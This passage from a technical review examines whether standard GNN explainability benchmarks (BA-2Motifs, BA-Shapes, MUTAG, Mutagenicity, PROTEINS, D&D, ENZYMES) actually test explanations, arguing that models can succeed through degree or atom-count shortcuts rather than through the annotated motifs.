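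Another problem is how Fontanesi and colleagues treated GNNExplainer. They judged it unreliable because its scores were mostly closer to those of the random baseline, so they did not score it against the high-degree nodes. Yet they took low plausibility from the other explainers as a sign that a model had learned a different rule. On BA-2Motifs with GESN, GNNExplainer scored 0.367 against the motif, which is worse than random and might have been informative.

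Changing the graphs would be a more direct test. Adding one edge between two tree nodes in a cycle graph raises its average degree to 2.08 without turning its motif into a house. A model that relies on average degree would then predict "house", while a model that recognises the two motifs should still predict "cycle".

Deletion scores would be as unhelpful here as with the oxygen-counting model. Suppose a model predicts "house" when the average degree is above 2.04. A house on its own has an average degree of 12/5 = 2.4, so the model still predicts "house". The tree left after deleting the house has an average degree of 38/20 = 1.9, so the prediction changes. The house therefore gets perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, even though the model does not detect houses. The two hubs on their own have an average degree of at most 1, so they fail the sufficiency test.

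### HouseColors as a contrast

Average degree cannot help a model on HouseColors, where it ranges from 2.03 to 2.35 in both classes. GESN's explanations match the annotation there, with an AUROC of 0.963 for Integrated Gradients and 0.994 for CAM. This fits the idea that GESN's lower scores elsewhere come from the degree rule. But HouseColors is also the only one of the four datasets with informative node features, and those might make the explainers more accurate regardless of which rule the model has learned.

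The check also covers only degree. A house in a single colour adds five nodes of that colour, so the numbers of green and blue nodes partly reveal the class. If a graph has 30 other nodes with random colours, guessing the class from the more common of the two colours would be correct about 87% of the time. The models' perfect accuracy suggests that they did not rely on this count alone, but they may have used it partly. Green and blue nodes inside the uniform house would be relevant under either rule, which could help keep plausibility high.

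### Reading the rule from the model

Some models make it possible to read the rule directly. GraphChef, the model that Müller and colleagues developed, is a GNN in which decision trees replace the trained networks inside each layer. It reached 100% accuracy on BA-2Motifs with a rule that is neither average degree nor recognition of both motifs:

1. Sort nodes by degree into 1, 2, and 3 or more.
2. Mark a node as a candidate if its degree is at least 2 and it has more neighbours of degree 3 or more than of degree 1.
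3. Count a candidate or other node as part of a house if at least two of its neighbours are candidates.
4. Predict "house" if at least five nodes pass, and "cycle" otherwise.

All five nodes of a house pass. In a cycle, only the node joined to the tree has degree 3, so the two nodes farthest from it are not candidates. The model does not check for a cycle, so a faithful explanation of a "cycle" prediction need not mark one. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the model that behaves the same way. In its example, only one node of the cycle received a high importance score.

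Longa and colleagues call it laziness when a network learns the pattern of one class and predicts the other when that pattern is absent. They saw signs of it in their version of GridHouse, where explanations with high plausibility had high fidelity for graphs with both motifs but low fidelity for graphs with only one. An average-degree rule could also contribute to this result, because it would make low-degree tree nodes count as evidence for the class with one motif.

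### BA-Shapes: when part of the house is enough

BA-Shapes, a node classification dataset, has a related problem. It is a single graph with 300 base nodes, 80 houses and some extra random edges. The model must decide whether a node belongs to a house and, if so, whether it is at the top, in the middle (a "shoulder") or at the bottom. The ground-truth explanation for every house node is the whole house.

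Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, tested whether a three-layer graph convolutional network, a common type of GNN, needed the whole house motif. They gave the model different parts of the graph and measured the entropy of its prediction, where lower entropy means less uncertainty. For bottom nodes, the house gave the lowest entropy, 0.95, compared with 1.16 for the full neighbourhood visible to the model. For shoulder nodes, the full neighbourhood gave slightly lower entropy than the house (0.93 against 0.96). For top nodes, the house (1.21) was barely better than the node alone (1.25).

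They then tried smaller motifs on left shoulder nodes. The triangle at the top of the house and the square at the bottom each led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with entropy about as low as for the whole house. An explainer that returned only one of these parts would lose points. Several parts of the house may contribute when all are present, so the result does not show that the model normally uses only the triangle.

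Himmelhuber and colleagues propose searching for the motif with the lowest entropy and highest accuracy for a particular GNN, and using it as the ground truth. This ties the annotation to the model, but it also favours explainers such as GNNExplainer that optimise a similar objective.

Their results also show that an explainer can have a high AUROC even when its highest-scoring edges do not preserve the model's prediction. GNNExplainer's AUROC for top nodes averaged 0.98, but when the researchers kept only its six highest-scoring edges, the number in a house, the prediction changed for 66% of these nodes. This is partly because edges outside the house far outnumber those inside, so an explainer can rank most outside edges below the house's edges and still place several near the top. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to such errors, was only 0.69.

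Degree is also informative in BA-Shapes. Base nodes tend to have many edges, and the rule that Müller and colleagues read from GraphChef first separates nodes of degree 3 or less from the rest. A decision tree given only each node's degree reached 86% accuracy, compared with 43% without that information.

Müller and colleagues found a similar effect in Tree-Grid, where the motif is a nine-node grid attached to a binary tree. On average, 92.7% of the nodes that GraphChef's explanations ranked highest were in the annotated grid, slightly more than eight out of nine. The researchers attribute the missing node to the rule, which can classify a corner node without checking the opposite corner.

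### The datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use BA-2Motifs as if the motif were the only possible explanation. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) calls the dataset's class signal "controlled and structurally localized" and uses it to test whether an explainer recovers motif-based rules. It also uses BA-Neg, whose four classes contain a house, a cycle, both or neither. If the base graphs are trees of similar size, average degree also separates these four classes. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) expects successful explainers to highlight the motif regardless of the random graph around it, and uses a different dataset, Spurious-Motif, to study spurious correlations.

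The assumption matters particularly for counterfactual explainers, which look for a small change to the graph that alters the prediction. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) scores these explainers partly on how close their changes are to the motif, and reports averages from 0.27 to 0.90 on BA-2Motifs. But if a model relies on average degree, adding an edge anywhere in a cycle graph changes its prediction, so a change far from the motif would be a correct counterfactual but receive a low score.

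One new variant happens to weaken the shortcut. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) removes one motif edge from each of one-third of the BA-2Motifs graphs and puts them in a third class, to test how models handle incomplete motifs. A graph whose house is missing an edge has the same average degree as a graph with an intact cycle. If half of the incomplete motifs are houses, average degree alone can classify at most five-sixths of the graphs correctly.

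BA-2Motifs is also useful in experiments that do not treat the motif as the correct answer. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) uses it to compare deletion scores computed by blocking the messages along an edge with scores computed by deleting the edge from the graph. For one GNN, which method gave the larger score depended on whether the study measured the model's raw output or its predicted probability. The degree shortcut does not invalidate this kind of comparison, because such comparisons examine how the scores behave rather than whether an explainer finds the house.

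*B-cos GNNs* is more cautious. It cites "known instabilities" of BA-2Motifs and adds two other datasets with annotated explanations. It also generates a new version of BA-2Motifs and lists it as meeting the criteria of RINGS, a framework for checking whether a dataset requires both features and structure. However, the node features in this version are the nodes' degrees. The graphs average 23.70 nodes and 48.40 edges, or 24.20 edges if that figure counts each edge in both directions. That is half an edge more than the number of nodes, as expected if the base graphs are trees and half of the motifs are houses. In that case, subtracting 2 from each node's degree and summing the results would give 0 for every cycle graph and 2 for every house graph. A baseline that uses only node features could therefore classify this version perfectly.

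Even so, the paper's own model seems to have learned the motif. Its predictions split exactly into contributions from individual nodes, so its explanations do not depend on a separate explainer. Ranking nodes by these contributions identified the motif's nodes with an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.89 for Integrated Gradients and 0.82 for GNNExplainer on an ordinary GIN. A model that only added up degrees would have given the largest contributions to the hubs.

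## MUTAG and Mutagenicity: what nitro groups do and do not explain

In BA-2Motifs, the correct explanation is known because the motifs were planted. For real molecules, the expected explanation comes from chemistry, and it may not fit the dataset a GNN is trained on. The best-known example is the claim that nitro groups explain mutagenicity, which researchers have applied to both MUTAG and Mutagenicity. Every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group, so having one cannot distinguish the classes. In Mutagenicity, four in five mutagens lack the nitro-bearing benzene ring that some researchers use as the ground truth.

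### Two datasets, often under one name

Both datasets label molecules by whether they are mutagenic.

| | MUTAG | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 188 | 4,337 |
| Average atoms per graph | 17.9 | 30.3 |
| Average bonds per graph | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Atom types | 7 | 14 |
| Original study | Debnath and colleagues, 1991 | Kazius, McGuire and Bursi, 2005 |

Debnath and colleagues studied aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, which have a nitro group and at least one benzene-like ring. In heteroaromatic compounds, the ring includes atoms other than carbon. The label records whether a compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. The researchers correlated mutagenicity with molecular orbital energies, which affect how readily a molecule gains or loses electrons, and with hydrophobicity, which is how poorly it mixes with water. Both depend on the whole molecule,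 so neither gives an explainer a clear set of atoms to mark.

Kazius and colleagues derived toxicophores, substructures associated with toxicity. A motif is therefore a more natural explanation for Mutagenicity than for MUTAG, but there is more than one toxicophore to look for.

Müller and colleagues (2022) list five works that use Mutagenicity but call it MUTAG. This matters because a claim that is true of one dataset can be false of the other.

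### How the nitro group became the expected answer

GNNExplainer is one of the five. Ying and colleagues describe their "MUTAG" as 4,337 molecules, which is the size of Mutagenicity, but cite Debnath and colleagues as the source. They trained a GNN on these molecules and showed some of GNNExplainer's explanations. They reported that the method correctly identified carbon rings, nitro groups (NO₂) and amino groups (NH₂, a nitrogen with two hydrogens), which they described as known to be mutagenic. Two competing methods, based on gradients and attention weights, missed the rings.

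Ying and colleagues checked selected molecules visually. They calculated explanation accuracy only for their synthetic datasets, where they had annotations. For the molecules, they judged an explanation correct if the highlighted atoms matched what they expected from chemistry. They also judged GNNExplainer's feature mask correct because it selected carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, but a model that only counted atoms could rely on the same four features.

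*XGNN* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) used MUTAG, the smaller dataset, whose molecules average 17.93 atoms. The method explains a class instead of a single prediction. It trains a generator to build a graph one edge at a time, rewarding it for raising the GNN's probability for the chosen class and penalizing it for breaking rules such as the maximum number of bonds per atom.

Yuan and colleagues' method often generated graphs with carbon rings and nitro groups for the mutagenic class. They acknowledged that MUTAG has no ground truth for explanations, but they cited Debnath and colleagues and called it a "chemical fact" that carbon rings and nitro groups are mutagenic. They took the match between the generated graphs and this claim as a sign that the GNN had captured the key patterns.

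The generated graphs were less consistent for chlorine. Chlorine was common in graphs generated for the non-mutagenic class, but when the generator started from other atoms, it also produced graphs with chlorine that the GNN classified as mutagenic. Yuan and colleagues suggested that this might reveal a limitation of the GNN. They judged the nitro result by whether it agreed with chemistry and the chlorine result by whether it was consistent, so only the chlorine result could count against the model.

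### A group that every molecule has

Müller and colleagues pointed out that a nitro group cannot be the correct explanation in MUTAG because every molecule has one. This follows from how Debnath and colleagues chose their compounds. Carbon rings have the same weakness because they are common to both classes, as *GNNInterpreter* notes.

The presence of a nitro group is constant in MUTAG, so $I(Y;M) = 0$. Its presence therefore has no class information that could be redundant with another cue, and no accurate model can rely on it alone. The fault in the oxygen-counting example was different, because there the nitro group did determine the class and a count could replace it.

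The nitro groups may still matter in other ways, since their number and position vary between molecules and a model could combine either with other evidence. Highlighting a nitro group may therefore be justified. For example, if nitro groups raise the model's output, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives them positive attribution even though molecules in the other class also contain them. That attribution can be faithful to the model without explaining why a molecule belongs to one class rather than the other.

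### The rule that a decision-tree network learned

DT+GNN, the 2022 version of the network that Müller and colleagues built from decision trees, makes it possible to read a rule for MUTAG directly:

1. Find the atoms with only one neighbour. Hydrogens are not in the graph, so these are mostly oxygens.
2. Count the atoms that have three neighbours with at least two neighbours each.
3. Predict "mutagenic" if there are at least four such atoms.

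Müller and colleagues report 89% accuracy for this rule. They describe the atoms it counts as having three connections, none of them to oxygen.

In nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with one nitro group, the only atom that qualifies under the rule is the carbon attached to the nitro group. Its neighbours are two ring carbons and the nitrogen, each of which has at least two neighbours. The nitrogen does not qualify because two of its neighbours are oxygens with no other bonds. Where two rings share a bond, as in naphthalene, both of the shared carbons qualify. The rule therefore counts shared ring carbons and nitro groups together, along with some other branching points.

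GraphChef, the 2024 version, learned a rule with different thresholds. It ignores the atom types at the start and rediscovers most oxygens from their single bond. Müller and colleagues summarise its two conditions for a mutagenic prediction:

- At least twelve atoms are not oxygen. (Strictly, some oxygens outside nitro groups count too.)
- At least eight atoms are oxygens, are attached to a pair of oxygens, or have at least three connections to atoms other than oxygen.

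A nitro group on a benzene-type ring accounts for four of the eight atoms in the second condition: its nitrogen, its two oxygens and the ring carbon it is attached to. Applying both rules by hand to five nitro compounds gives the following results.

| Molecule | 2022 rule: atoms counted (needs 4) | 2024 rule: first condition (needs 12) | 2024 rule: second condition (needs 8) | Prediction by both rules |
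|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene (one ring) | 1 | 7 | 4 | Non-mutagenic |
| 1-Nitronaphthalene (two rings) | 3 | 11 | 6 | Non-mutagenic |
| 1,5-Dinitronaphthalene (two rings, two nitro groups) | 4 | 12 | 10 | Mutagenic |
| 2-Nitroanthracene (three rings) | 5 | 15 | 8 | Mutagenic |
| 1-Nitropyrene (four rings) | 7 | 17 | 10 | Mutagenic |

The two rules agree on all five molecules, although they look different. In both, larger systems of joined rings and a second nitro group count towards mutagenicity. Müller and colleagues say the 2024 rule shows why nitro groups are associated with mutagenicity, but that the groups are not sufficient for it in MUTAG. The preference for more rings may also fit the original study, since molecules with more carbon rings tend to be more hydrophobic.

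A faithful explanation of the 2022 rule would score badly against the nitro annotation. In 1-nitropyrene, which has 19 non-hydrogen atoms, the rule counts seven carbons and none of the three atoms in the nitro group. If an explainer marks exactly those seven carbons, each nitro atom ranks below seven of the 16 carbons and ties with the other nine. The AUROC is 4.5/16, or 0.28, which is worse than random.

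Different models may learn different rules from MUTAG, because there are several ways to do well on it. In the 2024 paper, ordinary decision trees given only the number of atoms of each type averaged 83% accuracy. Adding the number of atoms of each degree raised this to 85%, and a GIN reached 88%. Müller and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, so each test set had about 19 molecules, and the five-point gap between atom counts and the GIN amounts to about one molecule per test set. Accuracy on MUTAG is too coarse to show that a GNN uses any motif. Experiments that alter the dataset's edges or features are a more direct test.

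### Attaching nitro groups to random graphs

In *GNNInterpreter*, Wang and Shen tested how one GNN responds to the number of nitro groups. They assume that molecules with more nitro groups are more likely to be mutagenic, which could be true even if every molecule has at least one. Their GNN had three graph convolutional layers followed by mean pooling and reached 94.7% test accuracy on MUTAG.

They generated 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and attached five groups of three nodes to each. Some were nitro groups and the rest were random. By varying the number of nitro groups from zero to five, they obtained six sets of 1,000 graphs.

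| Nitro groups attached | Mean probability of "mutagenic" | Graphs classified as mutagenic (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 242 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 604 |
| 5 | 0.929 | 929 |

Wang and Shen conclude that the GNN has learned to detect the number of nitro groups. The experiment shows that adding these groups raises the model's output on these graphs, a causal effect that correlations in MUTAG could not establish. But it is weaker evidence that the model recognises nitro groups as such.

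Adding nitro groups also changes the composition of the graph. Each group puts one nitrogen and two oxygens in place of three random atoms, so five groups contribute ten oxygens to a graph of 20 to 25 nodes. A model that responded only to the proportion of oxygens could produce a similar rise, and mean pooling makes proportions easy to compute.

One control would be to attach the same three atoms through an oxygen instead of the nitrogen, as in methyl nitrite. This removes the nitro group but keeps the number of edges and of atoms of each type the same. If the probability still rose to 0.93, the model would be responding to something other than the nitro group.

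The random graphs also differ from the molecules in MUTAG. The GNN classified most of the random graphs as mutagenic only when they had at least four nitro groups. A benzene ring with four nitro groups has 18 atoms, about the size of an average MUTAG molecule, so few molecules in the dataset can have that many nitro groups. Yet the GNN identifies the dataset's mutagens well, with an F1 score of 0.961. It must use other evidence in real molecules, perhaps the joined rings that the decision-tree networks counted.

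Another of Wang and Shen's results supports the same conclusion. Their explainer generates a graph that maximises the GNN's score for a class plus a similarity term, which rewards an embedding close to the average for that class's training graphs. For the mutagenic class, it produced a graph with five nitro groups. When they removed the similarity term, the nitro groups disappeared and the score for "mutagenic" was much higher. Wang and Shen dismiss the graphs generated without this term as too unlike the training data to be informative. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain predictions on real molecules, but the graphs still show that nitro groups are not necessary for a high score.

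The graph generated for the non-mutagenic class had no oxygen. This doesn't match MUTAG, where every non-mutagen has a nitro group and therefore at least two oxygens, although Wang and Shen saw it as perfectly aligned with their knowledge of the dataset. Their more convincing explanation is that the GNN predicts "non-mutagenic" unless a graph contains enough evidence of mutagenicity, just as GraphChef predicts "cycle" by default in BA-2Motifs.

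The test measures how one trained model responds, and another model with the same accuracy could respond differently. We cannot infer from any of this how nitro groups are distributed in MUTAG.

### Mutagens without the expected groups

Only some molecules in Mutagenicity have nitro groups, so the presence of one can carry information about the class. This made it possible to annotate nitro groups as the expected explanation. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to produce masks for many graphs, whereas GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for each graph. The paper's evaluation used nitro and amino groups as the motifs for mutagens.

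Not every mutagen has one of these groups. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that PGExplainer was trained on mutagens that have at least one of the two. This restriction ensures that each graph contains a group to mark, but not that the GNN uses it. If the GNN was trained on the full dataset, it also had to classify the mutagens that the evaluation left out, and it may apply what it learned from them to the remaining molecules.

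The selection could also favour PGExplainer over methods that explain each graph separately. PGExplainer trains its mask network on all the selected graphs together, each of which has a nitro or amino group. The network might therefore learn to highlight these groups partly because they recur, although its objective depends on the GNN's predictions, not the annotations.

Tan and colleagues, in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, objected to including the amino group. They gave two reasons:

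- According to Debnath and colleagues, amino compounds need microsomal activation (treatment with liver enzymes) to become fully mutagenic, and the dataset covers only tests without it.
- The 2021 paper on generative causal explanations had found that the presence of an amino group has very low correlation with the class.

The first reason confuses the two datasets. Debnath and colleagues described the tests behind the 188 molecules in MUTAG, but Tan and colleagues were working with the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, which may have been tested under different conditions. The second reason does not depend on this mistake, but amino groups could still matter in some molecules even if the correlation across the dataset is low.

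Tan and colleagues' own counts make it hard to accept their conclusion that a benzene ring with a nitro group (benzene-NO₂) is "the only discriminative motif in this dataset".

| | With benzene-NO₂ | Without benzene-NO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagens | 448 | 1,953 |
| Non-mutagens | 83 | 1,853 |

The presence of the motif is good evidence that a molecule is a mutagen, since 84% of the molecules that have it are mutagens, compared with 51% of those that don't. But 81% of the mutagens lack the motif. Predicting "mutagenic" exactly when the motif is present would be right for 53% of the molecules, slightly worse than calling every molecule a mutagen (55%). Knowing whether the motif is present supplies about 0.04 of the 0.99 bits needed to determine the class.

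Müller and colleagues found that decision trees given only atom counts averaged 71% accuracy on Mutagenicity, while a GIN averaged 81%. Counting atoms thus achieves about three-fifths of the GIN's improvement over always guessing "mutagen". The remaining ten-point gap is much larger than the variation between test sets, so the GIN probably does use structure in this dataset. However, it could be using many substructures, and the benzene-NO₂ annotation covers only one.

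### What filtering does: Mutag0

To obtain a dataset in which benzene-NO₂ does explain the class, Tan and colleagues kept only the 448 mutagens that have the motif and the 1,853 non-mutagens that lack it. They called the resulting 2,301 molecules Mutag0. They then trained a new GNN on this dataset, which reached 98% accuracy, and used benzene-NO₂ as the ground truth for its explanations. (They also introduced measures of whether an explanation is necessary and sufficient for a prediction, which need no ground truth.)

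The filter used to create Mutag0 removes 47% of the molecules, including all 83 non-mutagens that contain the benzene-NO₂ motif. Among the remaining molecules, a molecule is labelled mutagenic exactly when it contains the motif. A GNN trained on Mutag0 therefore learns to separate molecules with the motif from non-mutagens without it, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict mutagenicity in general.

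Making the motif perfectly predictive also doesn't prevent a model from using atom counts instead. Every benzene-NO₂ has at least six carbons, one nitrogen and two oxygens, so a molecule with fewer of any of these atoms must be in the negative class.

How far this helps depends on the non-mutagens. Suppose a model predicts "mutagenic" whenever a molecule has at least one nitrogen and two oxygens, and let $q$ be the share of non-mutagens in Mutag0 that pass this test. The model is right about all 448 mutagens and wrong about the share $q$ of the 1,853 non-mutagens, so

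$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1853}{2301}\,q \approx 1 - 0.81\,q$$

If 10% of the non-mutagens pass the threshold, the accuracy is 92%. To match the GNN's 98%, no more than about 2.4% of them could pass. That seems unlikely, because many common molecules, including every amino acid, have enough nitrogen and oxygen without a nitro group. However, a classifier given the counts of all 14 atom types could do better than this threshold. Tan and colleagues do not report such a structure-agnostic baseline for Mutag0, so the size of the overlap remains unknown.

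Filtering can also create redundancy within the motif. If few of the non-mutagens have a nitro group attached to anything other than a benzene ring, the nitro group alone is almost as informative as the full motif, and a model could ignore the ring. Excluding hydrogens, the annotation covers nine atoms: six ring carbons, the nitrogen and two oxygens. An explainer that faithfully marked only the three atoms of the nitro group would give the six ring carbons the same score as every atom outside the motif. Its AUROC would be 0.67, regardless of the molecule's size.

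A more careful filter would match the negative molecules to the positive ones in the numbers of nitrogens and oxygens, and include nitro groups attached to other structures. This would make the full motif harder to replace, but would leave an even smaller dataset.

### The annotation in later work

The expectation that mutagens have a ring and a nitro group persisted despite these objections. *PAGE* (2024) presents another generative explainer and shows explanations for three mutagens from Mutagenicity. For two of them, this explainer was the only method compared that found the complete carbon ring and the attached nitro group, which the paper describes as "always regarded as a feature of being mutagenic". The third molecule has no explicit motif, so the paper judges each explanation by how closely the GNN's output for it matches the output for the whole molecule.

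Tan and colleagues' counts show that most mutagens in the dataset lack benzene-NO₂, so the third molecule is closer to the usual case. The criterion used for that molecule is also the more relevant one for all three, because it depends on the GNN. An explanation that includes the whole ring and nitro group agrees with the annotation, but the GNN may not have needed every part.

For the second molecule, OrphicX, a competing explainer, left out the amino group, and the GNN classified what remained as non-mutagenic. The GNN may therefore have been using the amino group, which Tan and colleagues excluded from their ground truth. But OrphicX's explanation also left out other atoms, so restoring only the amino group and rerunning the GNN would be a better test.

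## PROTEINS, D&D and ENZYMES: classifying without the edges

Researchers could look for nitro groups in mutagens, but three popular protein datasets, PROTEINS, D&D and ENZYMES, have no agreed motif, so nobody can score explanations of them for plausibility. Classifiers that ignore edges do about as well on these datasets as GNNs, or better. A model can therefore be accurate by counting a protein's parts, and an explainer that highlights one region of the protein may misrepresent how the model works.

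### How a protein becomes a graph

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Parts of the chain coil into helices or line up in sheets, with turns between them. *Protein function prediction via graph kernels* (Borgwardt, Ong and colleagues, 2005) represents each helix, sheet or turn as a node. Edges join each node to its neighbours along the chain and to the three nearest nodes in space. PROTEINS and ENZYMES use this design. In D&D, each node is a single amino acid, and an edge joins any two that are less than 6 ångströms (0.6 nanometres) apart.

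| | PROTEINS | D&D | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 1,113 | 1,178 | 600 |
| Average nodes | 39.1 | 284.3 | 32.6 |
| Average edges | 72.8 | 715.7 | 64.1 |
| Node types | 3 | 89 | 3 |
| Classes | Enzyme or not | Enzyme or not | Six types of enzyme |

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Every protein in ENZYMES is an enzyme, and its class is the type of reaction it speeds up. All three datasets are in *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), a collection of more than 120 datasets for graph learning. Researchers sometimes mix up their descriptions. Müller and colleagues, for example, describe the nodes of PROTEINS correctly in one place, but elsewhere describe the dataset as having the amino-acid nodes and 6-ångström edges of D&D.

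Borgwardt and colleagues also attached measurements to each node. For each of four properties (hydrophobicity, volume, polarity and polarizability), a node has a total and three counts of how many amino acids have low, medium and high values. Two lengths, one in amino acids and one in ångströms, bring the number of measurements to 4 × 4 + 2 = 18. This matches the 18 extra features researchers commonly use with ENZYMES.

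These features already capture a good deal of a protein's shape, since whether a stretch of chain is a helix or a sheet depends on how it folds. A model without edges lacks only information about how these stretches are arranged.

### Why there is no motif to annotate

"Enzyme" is a broad category. Borgwardt and colleagues cite earlier findings that proteins with similar functions may have dissimilar structures, and vice versa. Changing a single amino acid can also alter what a protein does, but might hardly change a graph of its helices, sheets and turns.

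A shared motif is even less likely in D&D, which is named after Dobson and Doig. For *Distinguishing enzyme structures from non-enzymes without alignments* (2003), they chose proteins from a structurally non-redundant set, which leaves out close structural relatives. They wanted to predict function without searching for a similar protein whose function was already known.

Dobson and Doig found four kinds of feature most useful: secondary-structure content (how much of the protein is helix or sheet), amino acid frequencies, the number of disulphide bonds, and the size of the largest cleft in the surface. By counting node types, a model can estimate secondary-structure content in PROTEINS and amino acid frequencies in D&D. Before anyone trained a GNN on these graphs, there was therefore good reason to expect counting to work well.

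### The comparison by Errica and colleagues

Errica and colleagues set out to compare five GNNs fairly, because the published results were hard to compare. The GIN paper, for instance, reported accuracy on the validation graphs, which tends to be too high because researchers use those graphs to choose a model's settings. For DiffPool, a GNN that merges nodes into clusters, neither the paper nor the code made clear whether the reported accuracy came from validation or test graphs.

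Their procedure, nested model selection, keeps the test graphs out of every choice:

1. Split the dataset into ten parts, and use each part once as the test set.
2. Set aside 10% of the remaining graphs for validation. Try 32 to 72 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and number of layers, and keep the best.
3. Retrain the model three times with those settings and average the three test accuracies.
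4. Average the results over the ten test sets.

Every model received the same splits and node features. Across nine datasets, this took more than 47,000 training runs.

Errica and colleagues also tuned their structure-agnostic baseline. For PROTEINS and D&D, it is the same counting network they used for molecules, so its only input for a protein in PROTEINS is the number of helices, sheets and turns. For ENZYMES, it passes each node's features through a small network before adding up the results, so it can count more specific things, such as long helices with many hydrophobic amino acids.

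The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations. NCI1, a set of 4,110 molecules tested for activity against lung cancer cells, serves as a contrast.

| Model | D&D | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no edges) | 78.4 ± 4.5 | 75.8 ± 3.7 | 65.2 ± 6.4 | 69.8 ± 2.2 |
| DGCNN | 76.6 ± 4.3 | 72.9 ± 3.5 | 38.9 ± 5.7 | 76.4 ± 1.7 |
| DiffPool | 75.0 ± 3.5 | 73.7 ± 3.5 | 59.5 ± 5.6 | 76.9 ± 1.9 |
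| ECC | 72.6 ± 4.1 | 72.3 ± 3.4 | 29.5 ± 8.2 | 76.2 ± 1.4 |
| GIN | 75.3 ± 2.9 | 73.3 ± 4.0 | 59.6 ± 4.5 | 80.0 ± 1.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.9 ± 2.0 | 73.0 ± 4.5 | 58.2 ± 6.0 | 76.0 ± 1.8 |

On all three protein datasets, the baseline has a higher average than any of the GNNs. On NCI1, every GNN beats it by at least six points.

### What the standard deviations allow

Much of the spread comes from the small test sets. A test set from PROTEINS has about 111 graphs. If a model is right 76% of the time, its accuracy will vary by about four points between sets of that size through sampling alone, which is close to the 3.7 points in the table.

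An average over ten test sets is more precise than a single result. Treating the ten as independent, the standard error of the difference between two models is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{10}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. Comparing the baseline with the best GNN on each dataset gives the following results, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Baseline minus best GNN | Standard error |
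|---|---|---|
| D&D | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| PROTEINS | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| ENZYMES | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| NCI1 | −10.2 | 0.8 |

On D&D and PROTEINS, the baseline's lead is too small to show that it is really better. Allowing two standard errors, the best GNN could be ahead by at most about two points on D&D and one on PROTEINS. The baseline probably does have an advantage on ENZYMES, and the GNNs certainly have one on NCI1. These figures are rough because the training sets overlap. All the models used the same splits, so comparing them split by split would be more precise.

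Errica and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that edges matter in NCI1. GIN could fit the training graphs almost perfectly, while a baseline with 10,000 hidden units and no regularization reached only about 67% accuracy on them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary baseline classified 69.8% of the test graphs correctly, so 67% is unlikely to be the most that atom counts allow. The large baseline may have trained badly.

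### Two ways to read a tie

When a GNN does no better than the baseline, Errica and colleagues think the task may not need graph structure, or the GNN may have failed to use it well. They suggest that experts in the field can check whether a task needs structure. It is harder to tell whether a GNN has failed to use structure, because the result also depends on the architecture, its settings and the amount of training data.

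For the protein datasets, they lean towards blaming the GNNs. They argue that structure is known to affect the properties of molecules, citing a 1963 paper on chemical structure and biological activity. That paper is weak support for a claim about graphs of helices and sheets. The features that Dobson and Doig found useful suggest that composition alone is very informative. Still, disulphide bonds and clefts depend on how the parts of a protein fit together, so the edges may well hold further information that is hard to learn from about 1,100 examples.

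Neither reading shows what a trained GNN uses to classify graphs. A GNN with 73.7% accuracy on PROTEINS could be counting nodes imperfectly or relying on arrangements of nodes that happened to predict the class in the training graphs.

Whether edges help also depends on what the node features contain. Errica and colleagues tested this on five datasets of social networks whose nodes have no features. In one of them, IMDB-BINARY, each network links actors who appeared in the same films, and the class is the film genre. When they gave every node the same feature, the baseline could use only the number of nodes, and its accuracy was 50.7%. When they used each node's degree as its feature, the baseline's accuracy rose to 70.8%, almost as high as GIN's 71.2%. However, the baseline was then no longer structure-agnostic, because a node's degree is a count of its edges. On REDDIT-BINARY, a set of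 discussion threads, GIN was still more accurate when degrees were used, with 89.9% against the baseline's 82.2%.

### Other tests of counting

Researchers working on graph kernels had noticed the pattern before 2020. A graph kernel is a function that measures how similar two graphs are, so that a standard classifier can sort them. In their 2015 abstract *Graph kernel benchmark datasets are trivial*, Orlova, Alamgir and von Luxburg tried using only the node labels, or only the number of nodes, on six datasets.

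Schulz and Welke ran a larger test in *On the Necessity of Graph Kernel Baselines*. Their "No-Graph" kernel compares graphs by their label counts. It reached 76.7% on D&D and 74.6% on PROTEINS, and none of the established kernels that finished running differed significantly from it on either dataset. On NCI1, it reached 69.9%, while the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which compares the neighbourhoods around nodes, reached 84.7%.

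Schulz and Welke describe their kernel as using no structural information, but it counts edges as well as nodes. These two numbers give the average degree, which is enough to solve BA-2Motifs. Their result for the protein datasets therefore shows that a model doesn't need to know which nodes are joined, but it may still need the number of edges. The baseline of Errica and colleagues is the stricter test.

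The two studies also differ on ENZYMES. Schulz and Welke used only the three node types. Their kernel reached 43.3%, and the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, which uses neighbourhoods, did significantly better at 50.7%. Errica and colleagues included the 18 extra features, and no GNN beat their baseline's 65.2%. The methods differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that edges help with ENZYMES mainly when the node features are poor.

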